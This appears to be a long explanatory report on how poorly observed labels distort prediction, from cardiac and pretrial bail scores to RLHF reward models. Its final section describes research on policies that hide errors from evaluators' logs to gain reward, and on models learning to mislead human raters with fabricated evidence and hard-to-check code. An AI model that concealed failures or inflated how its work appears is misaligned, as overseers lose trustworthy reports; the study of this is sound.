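Models with the same target can also differ on unlabeled cases even when they are similarly accurate on labeled ones. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal problem had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances. Models with similar AUCs for patients with known outcomes gave substantially different estimates for the others. The models' estimates differed too much to all be right, though the experts' estimates may be wrong as well.

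Whether a model can recover a target from its inputs is hard to judge from what a doctor can see in them. NSTEMI lacks the best-known ECG sign of a heart attack, yet the model trained on it ranked untested patients almost as well as the STEMI model did. AlphaGalileo's *AI Model Shows High Accuracy in Heart Attack Detection*, a news release about 2025 cardiology conference research, reports that another ECG model detected blocked arteries better than expert clinicians and as well as a troponin test. Its developers designed it for emergency patients in general rather than a preselected high-risk group.

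What reversed the ranking in the simulation could also affect a bail report. Judges may release people with long records only when something unrecorded reassures them. Those people would then do better than their records suggest, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk for people with long records. New York's judges showed little sign of such private knowledge, so a full reversal is unlikely there.

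Selective labels can also make a good model look bad. Corbin and colleagues simulated a tool that tells doctors when a laboratory test has a predictable result, so that they can skip it. When doctors follow its advice, only the hard cases get labels. The AUC measured on those cases was up to 20% lower than the tool's real AUC, a large enough drop that a hospital might withdraw a tool that works.

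Their solution is to withhold the advice at random in a small share of cases. If the share is 5%, each of those cases counts 20 times in the evaluation. This recovered the true AUC in the simulation, because the chance of getting a label no longer depended on anything unrecorded. A hospital can easily do this with a routine blood test. Catheterization carries risks, so few doctors would perform it on randomly chosen patients who seem well. Evaluators of ECG models will therefore usually have to rely on what later happens to untested patients.

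## How much weight to give each output

A judge who reads a bail report has to combine predictions that rest on evidence of different quality. When one system predicts several things, a simple rule would be to rely on each prediction in proportion to how observable its target is. A judge who followed this rule would rely more on the failure-to-appear score than on the new-arrest score, because courts see absences directly but learn of new crime mostly through arrests.

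### The argument for the rule

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should rely on a prediction only as far as they have evidence that it tracks the target.
2. For a trained model, most of that evidence comes from comparing its predictions with labels.
3. The comparison reveals less about the target when many cases have no label, or when the labels match the target poorly.
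4. Therefore, if two outputs predict their own labels equally well, people have reason to rely more on the one whose target is better observed.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion is weaker than the rule because it ranks two outputs without showing that reliance should be *proportional* to anything. Observability also has no single scale. Labels for a yes-or-no outcome that are wrong half the time are no better than coin flips, but perfect labels for a random half of the cases are nearly as useful as a complete set. The argument also leaves out recoverability. Hospitals keep excellent records of whose arteries they reopened, yet the ECG models that predicted this label well ranked untested patients backwards.

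Nobody appears to have defended the rule in print in this general form. The closest advice is in *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a brief from the research organization MDRC. In it, Porter, Redcross and Miratrix (2020) suggest testing risk scores against outcomes that are less prone to bias, such as serious crime, arrests that end in conviction, and repeated failures to appear. This advice is about choosing a label and doesn't cover how a judge should weigh one output against another.

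Using convictions instead of arrests as the label reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose police arrest 60% of offenders and 2% of everyone else, and courts convict half of the arrested offenders and a tenth of the arrested innocents. Switching to convictions cuts the share of innocent people with a record from 2% to 0.2%, but raises the share of offenders without one from 40% to 70%. The underlying difficulty is that "crime data does not exist," as the online guide *Bias in estimating predicting probabilities* puts it.

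### When to trust an expert

Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked a similar question about people in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which examines when a professional's intuition is worth trusting. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had studied skilled firefighters and nurses, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues to what will happen, and the professional must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The professional's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

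Valid cues correspond roughly to recoverability for a model, and clear feedback to observability. Kahneman and Klein also found that the same person can be expert at one task and not at another, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may be good with "hard" data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Likewise, one of a model's outputs can deserve more trust than another, even though both come from the same inputs and the same developer.

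Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. A police force that sends patrols where past arrests were high, and then makes more arrests there, gets similar feedback.

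However, the parallel does not justify replacing a doubtful score with a judge's hunch. Judges also learn about crime through arrests, and they see fewer cases than a model does. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, cite a study in which New Jersey judges predicted which of 960 defendants would reoffend. Their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with outcomes 20 years later. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms tend to beat people where cues are weak, mainly because algorithms are consistent. But they also list "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the conditions for building an algorithm, and arrest meets that condition only if the court wants to predict arrest.

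### Two scores of 0.30

Trusting an output less could mean at least three different things. A judge could lower the number, treating a 30% risk as 20%. The judge could also keep the number but assume the true value may lie in a wider range around it, or leave the estimate alone and give it less weight in the decision.

Suppose a report gives a defendant a 0.30 chance of missing court and a 0.30 chance of arrest, and both figures match the recorded rates among similar people. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

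| | Missed court date | New crime |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of true events that leave a record | 98% | 40% to 80% |
| Share of other people with a false record | 2% | 0% to 5% |
| True chance | about 0.29 | about 0.33 to 0.75 |

The last row comes from the correction formula used earlier for arrests. For missed dates, it gives (0.30 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02), or 0.29. For crime, the lowest value is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.33, and the highest is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

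The arrest score needs a much wider range, as the rule's supporters would expect, but every value in that range is above 0.30. A judge who lowered the score out of distrust would move it further from the truth, because most errors in this label are offenses that nobody recorded.

The direction of the error depends on the outcome. If the same error rates applied to a violent-arrest score of 0.06, the true chance could be from 0.01 to 0.15, so a judge couldn't safely raise or lower the score. A judge who wants to know the chance of flight would need to lower the failure-to-appear score. Roughly one in six felony defendants who miss court are still missing after a year. If the same share of missed dates were flight, a 0.30 chance of missing court would mean about a 0.05 chance of flight.

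The range for crime comes from not knowing how often police catch people like this defendant, and that rate may be 40% in one neighborhood and 80% in another. A score that is too low for one resident of the first neighborhood will be too low for the others too, so the mistakes won't cancel out over many cases the way random sampling errors in opinion polls do.

### When the range affects the decision

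Suppose a court is deciding whether to impose a condition, such as electronic monitoring, that would prevent a new offense. Let L be the harm of an offense that the court could have prevented, and C the harm of imposing the condition on someone who would not have offended. If p is the chance of an offense, imposing the condition does less harm on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

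The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a preventable offense is four times as bad as a needless condition, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. The whole range from 0.33 to 0.75 lies above it, so the court should impose the condition, and better data would not change that decision. If a needless condition is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.80 and the court should not impose it, wherever the true value falls in the range. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.50 and the right decision depends on the detection rate, which is unknown.

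A court in that position still has to decide. If it thinks 0.33 and 0.75 are equally likely, the average is 0.54 and it should impose the condition. A narrower range with the same average would lead to the same choice, because expected harm depends only on the average. The width does affect the value of finding out more. If the court could learn which figure was right before deciding, it would avoid about a sixth of the harm of one mistake per defendant. With a threshold of 0.20 or 0.80, it would avoid none.

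By the same formula, if a court halves the weight of the arrest score, the effect is the same as treating an offense as half as bad, which raises a threshold of 0.50 to 0.67. That is an odd way to express doubt about a probability, since the offense would do as much harm as before.

Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term *omitted payoff bias* for the distortion that arises when a decision depends on several things and the algorithm predicts only some of them. This bias is severe in sentencing, where judges also consider remorse and culpability, and milder in bail, where they mainly consider flight risk and public safety. A court that gave its arrest scores no weight because arrests are a poor record of crime would also omit a payoff, by treating new crime as harmless.

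The threshold formula is also incomplete, because it assumes that the condition works. Two defendants might each have a 50% chance of a new arrest if released without conditions, while monitoring would reduce one's chance to 10% and the other's only to 45%. A risk score treats them alike, though the court has far more reason to monitor the first. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for scores that account for the effect of the intervention. It distinguishes people who would not reoffend either way, people who would reoffend only without the intervention, people who would reoffend either way, and people who would reoffend only with it. Nobody can see what the same person would have done under both decisions, so even perfect arrest records would leave part of this unobserved.

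### Objections to the rule

Some of the worst harms, such as rape, are also among the hardest to observe, so a rule that gives less weight to outputs with poorly observed targets would do the least to prevent them. In the New York study, for example, relying on missed court dates alone would have given up most of the possible reduction in arrests for the most serious crimes.

This objection defeats the version of the rule that shrinks an output's influence, but not the version that widens its range, because a wider range shows uncertainty about how likely a harm is without treating the harm as a smaller concern. In the example, the chance of a new offense is at least 0.33, and the chance of a missed court date is 0.29. A new offense is therefore the larger expected harm throughout its range, as long as the court considers it at least as bad as a missed court date.

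Weak evidence should count for less in one setting, the decision to detain someone, which is the most important decision in bail. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* points out that US courts permit detention only when no conditions of release can give reasonable assurance against flight or serious crime, and that PSA scores alone should not justify it. A court that must be fairly sure before it jails someone can't just use the average of a wide range. It might reasonably use the low end instead, which for the violent-arrest score of 0.06 was a chance of about 1%. The same score could still justify a phone call or a curfew. So how much observability matters depends on how much proof the decision requires.

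Another worry is that the rule favors whatever is easy to record, as happened with the algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for need. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, describe how this could happen in child protection. Hotline staff want to know whether a child is at risk, but the models they use predict whether the child will go into foster care, because agencies record that. If staff adopted the model's criterion, they might stop investigating families who would benefit from other kinds of help, and parents might come to see every visit as a threat to take their children.

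Defenders of the rule can reply that it concerns targets, and that spending and foster care are only well-observed labels. The targets are need and risk, which are harder to observe in the data, so the rule would give both outputs less weight. This reply is correct, but it relies on people remembering the target when the score is named after the label, and the PSA's own documents equated label and target for years.

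The rule also treats each output separately, even though one output can be evidence about another. New York defendants who were likely to miss court were also more likely to be arrested again, so an output with a well-observed target can support one with a poorly observed target. But a judge who sees two high PSA scores may treat them as two independent pieces of evidence, when both come largely from the same few facts. Adjusting each score for how observable its target is would not remove this double counting.

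State law usually determines which outcomes a pretrial tool should predict, as Ludwig and Mullainathan note. In New York, for instance, judges could not consider new crime, however well anyone measured it. Where a statute names both flight and danger, a judge can't ignore one because the data on it are poor. How observable each outcome is can then guide only how confident the judge should be about it.

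### How courts combine the scores

Officials usually settle the weights before a judge sees the case. In the process described in APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local team of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and others draws a grid with the six failure-to-appear scores on one side and the six new-arrest scores on the other. Each box contains a release level, and a separate table lists the conditions for each level, from court reminders alone to frequent check-ins or electronic monitoring. The grid doesn't include detention. It applies only after a judge has decided to release someone, and the judge may depart from it.

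Teams fill in the boxes differently. The 21-year-old shoplifter from the beginning has a failure-to-appear score of 4 and a new-arrest score of 5. The City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix* would put him at level 4 of 5, while the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, would put him at level 2 of 3.

The Calaveras grid prints a success rate beside each score, which makes it possible to work out what weights it implies. Consider two defendants:

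| Scores (failure to appear / new arrest) | Chance of missing court | Chance of new arrest | Release level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 4 | 35% | 32% | 3 |
| 5 / 5 | 31% | 45% | 2 |

The person with the lower release level is 13 percentage points more likely to be arrested and 4 points less likely to miss court. At this spot in the grid, the county weights a point of the risk of missing court more than three times as heavily as a point of arrest risk. New Orleans puts both people at level 5.

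Calaveras's officials may not have intended this, but a six-by-six grid makes it easy to treat a step on one scale as equal to a step on the other. From the lowest score to the highest, the chance of missing court rises by only 24 percentage points, while the chance of arrest rises by 44. Steps within a scale can also be uneven. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) found that each step on the new-arrest scale went with a roughly similar rise in arrests, but found weak evidence that the steps on the failure-to-appear scale were uneven.

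The same score can also correspond to different risks in different counties. A new-arrest score of 6 goes with a 47% chance of staying arrest-free in the Calaveras grid and a 70% chance in Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*. Someone with a failure-to-appear score of 2 and a new-arrest score of 4 has a 32% chance of arrest and gets level 1 in Calaveras, but has a 22% chance and gets level 2 in Boone County, though each county decides what its levels involve.

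If the available conditions can get people to court but can't prevent crime, the failure-to-appear score is more useful for choosing among them. That is a good reason for such grids to favor this score, and it has little to do with observability. According to APPR's guide, reminders improve court attendance, and monitoring seems to do so for people at moderate or higher risk. Studies have generally not found that monitoring reduces arrests.

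The violent-arrest flag has no row or column in the grid, so each place handles it separately. New Orleans raises a flagged person by one level. A framework from Arizona Courts skips the grid and recommends maximum conditions for anyone who has the flag or faces one of a list of violent charges. Multnomah County gives the flag no weight and doesn't show it to judges. Arizona's choice makes sense if the seriousness of violence matters most, and Multnomah County's makes sense if accuracy matters most.

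Many teams also add rules for serious charges, since someone with no record will have very low scores even when accused of a first-degree violent offense. The MDRC brief warns that such rules can introduce bias. If a listed charge is more common among Black defendants and doesn't help predict the outcome, moving people with that charge up a level creates a disparity that the scores didn't have.

### What judges do with the recommendations

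Two randomized trials suggest that judges give modest weight to the PSA and its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received both with cases in which the judge received neither. The judge's decision about cash bail differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 24% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge better at identifying people who would miss court or be arrested. Following it automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's for missed court dates and violent arrests, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it.

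Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the PSA framework. When it recommended release without cash bail, they agreed in about 20% of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and about 28% if they had.

Neither trial shows how judges weigh the separate outputs, because both tested a single combined recommendation. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges thought aloud as they considered PSA cases. They looked first at whether the charge was a felony and whether the violence flag was on, and one admitted to having "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" in favor of the facts behind them. Some deferred to the recommendation when it was close to their own view. Of the outputs, these judges gave the most attention to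 the violence flag, whose target is one of the hardest to observe, though they may have been responding to the stakes.

Judges' own mistakes are also unequally visible. The public may hear about it and blame the judge if a released defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence that this affects judges' decisions. Kentucky judges already received a risk prediction for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk cases. The predictions stayed the same, but judges chose no money bail about 50% more often in those cases, an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points.

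If judges had cared only about the risk, a recommendation based on a prediction they already had should not have changed their decisions. Albright argues that it did because the legislature would now share the blame for a bad outcome. The recommendation had a smaller effect for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less. If a court tells its judges to discount the arrest score, they may still fear releasing someone who is later arrested, because that is the one error people can see.

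### Correcting a label, or measuring the target better

Discounting an output does not reduce the underlying uncertainty. The alternatives are to estimate the label's errors and correct for them, or to collect better data.

Correction isn't always worthwhile. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses to check proxies before relying on them. The paper proves that applying a standard correction to an already adequate proxy increases its average error, because estimating the correction from a limited sample adds noise. A court would gain little by changing a failure-to-appear score from 0.30 to 0.29. In two of the six uses the paper details, the checks led Meta to reject every candidate proxy.

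The arrest score needs correcting more, but the formula requires error rates that courts don't have. In *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) tried to estimate such rates from 1,990 records from Prince William County, Virginia, which didn't show what any defendant did after the first arrest. The records included the recommendation of a risk tool, the VPRAI, and the judge's decision to detain or release. They treated these as two imperfect measures of an unobserved outcome, whether the person would miss court or reoffend.

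Their model has three parts. The first relates the hidden fact to past missed court dates, unemployment, drug use and past violent arrests. The second gives the tool's error rates and the third gives the judge's, both of which can vary by race. An algorithm searches for the values that make the observed pattern of recommendations and decisions most likely. Swapping "would fail" and "would not fail" produces a second solution that fits equally well, so the researchers chose between the two by assuming that the tool does better than chance.

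An estimated 17.9% of defendants would have missed court or reoffended. The tool recommended detention for 86.0% of the Black defendants in that group and 49.3% of the white ones. Among defendants who would have done neither, judges detained 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.7% of white ones.

These figures depend heavily on how the model is built. Race appears only in the two parts about errors, so the model counts any racial difference that the four risk factors don't explain as a mistake by the tool or the judge. The tool also uses the current charge, which the first part leaves out, so a difference in charges between the groups could look like bias. The four risk factors are the kind of information the tool scores, which may help explain its 99.6% rate of clearing people who would have caused no trouble. If the tool and the judges share a mistaken belief about who is risky, the model can't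 detect it. Because the study combines missed dates with new crime, it can't help a court decide how much weight to give each.

More labels would make the problem easier. Each yes-or-no label has two unknown error rates, and the true rate is one more unknown. Two labels therefore give five unknowns but only three independent facts, because the frequencies of the four possible answer combinations must sum to one. Three labels give seven unknowns and seven facts, so a solution becomes possible. With four labels there are more facts than unknowns, and the extra facts can test whether the assumptions hold.

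*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) builds on this idea for texts that several AI models have labeled. The counting works only if the labels' errors are independent once the truth is known. Egami and Shin relax this a little by allowing errors to share a cause that is recorded in the data, such as how difficult a text is. Arrests, charges and convictions would badly violate this assumption, because an offense that police never hear about is missing from all three. A method that relies on agreement would treat that offense as if it had never happened.

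A court needs a second source whose errors don't depend on the police. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, develop a method that uses such a source. Their example is damage from natural disasters, which some counties report less fully than others but which sensors measure independently of county staff. Hospital records of assault injuries might serve as the second source for violence, if a court could lawfully link them to defendants. But hospital records are also incomplete, and most victims could not say whether the attacker was on pretrial release.

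Agreement among experts is another possible source. In 2021, De-Arteaga and colleagues extended their earlier method, which learns from hotline staff when they agree. The new version was better at identifying children whom staff considered at high risk but a model trained on foster-care placements missed. Both versions work only if the experts are right.

A random audit requires fewer assumptions. Someone establishes the truth for a small sample, and analysts use it to correct the rest. Egami and Shin point out that such methods need no assumptions about the label's errors, as long as the analyst controls how the sample is drawn. Darmon and colleagues make a related point about weights. A company that picks posts for review at random knows each post's chance of selection, while one that reviews only posts users have flagged has to guess how those posts differ from the others.

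A court could cheaply audit missed hearings by having staff pick 200 at random and find out what happened in each case. If 30 turned out to be deliberate evasion, the court would know that evasion accounted for 15% of missed hearings, give or take 5 percentage points, and could adjust how it reads the failure-to-appear score. Staff would have to keep looking for the people who were hardest to reach, since they are the most likely to have fled.

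Crime is much harder to audit. Checking a sample of arrests would reveal false ones but not missed offenses, so the audit would have to include people who weren't arrested. The best available method is probably a confidential survey of randomly chosen released defendants, run by researchers who can promise not to tell the court. Suppose such a survey found 150 people who admitted an offense, 60% of whom had been arrested. Allowing for chance, the detection rate would be between about 52% and 68%, if people answered honestly. For the defendant with a score of 0.30, the range for the true chance of an offense would then narrow from 0.33–0.75 to 0.40–0.58.

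That would settle the decision for a court with a threshold of 0.35 or 0.60, but not for one with a threshold of 0.50. It would also be an average for the whole county. To learn whether police detect crime equally well in two neighborhoods, researchers would need a large enough sample from each.

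## Reward models trained on what people can see

If a court relies too heavily on an arrest score, its decisions get worse but the score stays the same. Developers of AI assistants, by contrast, train a *reward model* to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then use its scores to train a second model to produce answers that score higher. Companies have used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and many other systems. If people can see only part of what makes an answer good, a reward model has the same weakness as an arrest score, and training a model to score well can make that weakness much worse.

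### From comparisons to a reward

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers ask raters to compare pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to turn these choices into a reward. It assumes that each answer has an unseen quality r, and that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

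P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers of equal quality each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the rewards that make the raters' choices most likely. For example, if three-quarters of raters prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1.1. Only differences in reward affect the fit, so adding 5 to every reward would fit the choices equally well.

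Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, this number is a weighted sum of a few thousand features that the language model computes from the question and answer.

The model that developers then train is called the *policy*, because it is a rule for choosing answers. Training adjusts it to maximize

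average reward − τ × distance from the starting model.

The KL divergence measures this distance, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The number τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the policy may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the same human choices.

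### What the comparisons leave out

Raters compare only the answers they are shown, so the reward model's training data covers a limited range. Training leads the policy to produce answers unlike those in the data, and the reward model then has to extrapolate, as a bail model does for defendants whom no judge releases. Developers can fix this more easily than courts can, because they can sample new answers and pay people to compare them. The penalty for moving far from the starting policy also helps, because it keeps the policy's answers similar to the rated ones.

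More ratings do not make a reward model more faithful to the actual quality of answers, because each rating records how an answer looked to the rater. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people gave positive feedback because the hand seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle.

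The gap is harder to notice with text. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a user asked two models about the president of South Africa. One answered "Jacob Zuma." The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether that was for its accuracy, length or cautious tone. If raters often choose longer, more cautious answers without checking the facts, the reward model will learn to favor length and caution.

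Whether a reward model can recover a target depends on its input. If a rater has read a document that the reward model doesn't receive, even perfectly accurate ratings can't teach the model to recognize whether an answer is faithful to that document.

### Training toward how things look

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the basic theory of what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happens. They use four quantities:

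- s is everything that happens while an AI agent works, including errors that the evaluator doesn't see.
- G(s) is the true return, or how good s is by the evaluator's own values.
- O(s) is what the evaluator observes, such as a log of the agent's work.
- B(s | o) is the evaluator's belief, or the probability that the evaluator gives to s after observing o.

An evaluator who has only a log can rate it by how good the events behind it probably were. The value of s as it appears to the evaluator is therefore

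G_obs(s) = the sum, over every possible s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Ordinary RLHF treats each rating as a judgment of what really happened. Lang and colleagues show that, even with unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs instead of G, apart from an added constant. The highest-scoring policy is therefore the one whose behavior looks best on average.

Suppose an agent installs software, and an evaluator reads the log and scores a successful installation 1 and a failed one 0. An *open* policy leaves its error messages in the log and succeeds 60% of the time. The evaluator can tell which runs failed, so the policy receives an average score of 0.6. A *hiding* policy suppresses all messages, so its log is empty, and it succeeds only 50% of the time. The evaluator believes that runs with empty logs succeed 80% of the time, so every run receives 0.8, and RLHF will favor the hiding policy.

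| | Open policy | Hiding policy |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average overestimate | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average underestimate | 0 | 0.10 |

The last two rows come from comparing each run's reward with its true value. When the hiding policy fails, which is half the time, the evaluator overestimates the run by 0.8. When it succeeds, the evaluator underestimates the run by 0.2. The average reward therefore exceeds the true success rate by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

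The problem is the evaluator's mistaken belief about empty logs, not bad goals or dishonest ratings. The hiding policy scores higher whenever the evaluator thinks that more than 60% of runs with an empty log succeeded. An evaluator who knew how the hiding policy worked would estimate 50%, and the open policy would score higher. Lang and colleagues note that evaluators who knew exactly how a policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would give the right feedback on average even if they observed nothing, but real evaluators rate runs because they don't know how the policy behaves.

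### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy trained like this can go wrong compared with another policy, such as the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: evaluators overestimate the policy by more on average, and it earns a higher reward.
- *Overjustification*: evaluators underestimate the policy by less on average, but its true return is lower.

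The hiding policy shows deceptive inflation relative to the open one. The term implies only that training has favored behavior that gives people false beliefs, not that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because it involves giving people accurate information. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and logs only its errors. Its log is empty after a success, but a suspicious evaluator thinks that only 60% of runs with an empty log succeeded. The evaluator's average estimate of the agent's return is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the agent instead printed a long record of every step, the evaluator would recognize each success, but having to read the record would reduce the value of a success from 1 to 0.8. The estimated return would then be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. RLHF favors the long record even though the true return falls from 0.90 to 0.72. Lang and colleagues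 compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem concerns cases in which RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best. If the same events always produce the same observations, then the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy that RLHF would not have chosen. The proof is short. For any policy,

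average reward = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The preferred policy has a higher average reward than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so its overestimate minus its underestimate must be larger. This means its overestimate is higher, its underestimate is lower, or both. A higher overestimate together with the higher reward is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimate together with the lower return is called overjustification.

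The theorem doesn't predict how large the loss will be or how often RLHF will choose the wrong policy. It assumes unlimited comparisons and evaluators whose beliefs depend only on what they observe and whose choices follow the formula for A and B. It also leaves out anything the agent tells the evaluator about its own work, but real assistants describe their work all the time and can create false beliefs that way too.

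A large overestimate doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which evaluators overestimate the best policy and another in which they underestimate a suboptimal one. An auditor who finds that people overrate an agent knows the ratings are wrong, but to judge the policy, the auditor still needs to know what other policies would have achieved.

### Why a lower weight is not enough

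Nobody trains defendants to score well on a bail report, so if a court can correct a score, it can expect the correction to last for a while. But in RLHF, the policy changes in response to the reward, so the reward model's average error can grow even if the reward model stays the same.

In the installation example, suppose the starting model uses the hiding policy in 10% of runs and the open one in 90%. The average reward is 0.62 and the true success rate is 0.59, so the reward is too high by only 0.03. A developer who checked a sample of runs at this point might reasonably consider the reward accurate enough.

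With the distance penalty in the training formula, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of hiding by e^(difference in reward / τ). The difference in reward is 0.2, so if τ is 0.05, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 6:1.

| | Share of runs that hide failures | Average reward | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Trained with half the weight on the reward | 45% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
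| Trained with full weight | 86% | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Halving the weight has the same effect as doubling τ. It slows the agent's move toward hiding but doesn't change its direction, so any amount of training on this reward makes the agent worse. Subtracting the error of 0.03 that the developer found before training would have no effect, because RLHF responds only to differences in reward.

Training on an imperfect reward doesn't always do harm. If the agent could learn to succeed 90% of the time with its failures visible, it would earn 0.9, which is more than it would earn by hiding them. The outcome depends on whether the work or its appearance is easier to improve. A weight chosen by studying the untrained model can't account for this, because the study measures the error only on what that model already does.

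A developer could instead lower the reward only for runs that the evaluator couldn't fully see. If the plausible success rate for an empty log is between 0.5 and 0.8, the developer could score it at 0.5, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding what it did. But this also penalizes an agent that works quietly and well, and may push it toward overjustification, which means sacrificing performance to make its work look good to the evaluator.

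### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Lang and colleagues tested their theory in simulations as simple as these examples, with a simulated evaluator. The agent started hiding errors at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted. Experiments with people are harder to interpret.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten.

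For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

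| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely rose. After RLHF, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. People spent at least as much time on these outputs as on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

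Many researchers took this as evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that. They examined the code and found that training had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

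The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. Training could therefore improve little except how persuasive the arguments were. Chandna and colleagues also found that their copies of the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of cases.

They repeated one of the three setups, question answering with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. When correct answers can earn more reward, a model has less to gain from answers that only look correct.

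The missing text doesn't fully explain the original pattern, however. When the researchers kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or prompting must also have mattered, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that missing information was entirely responsible.

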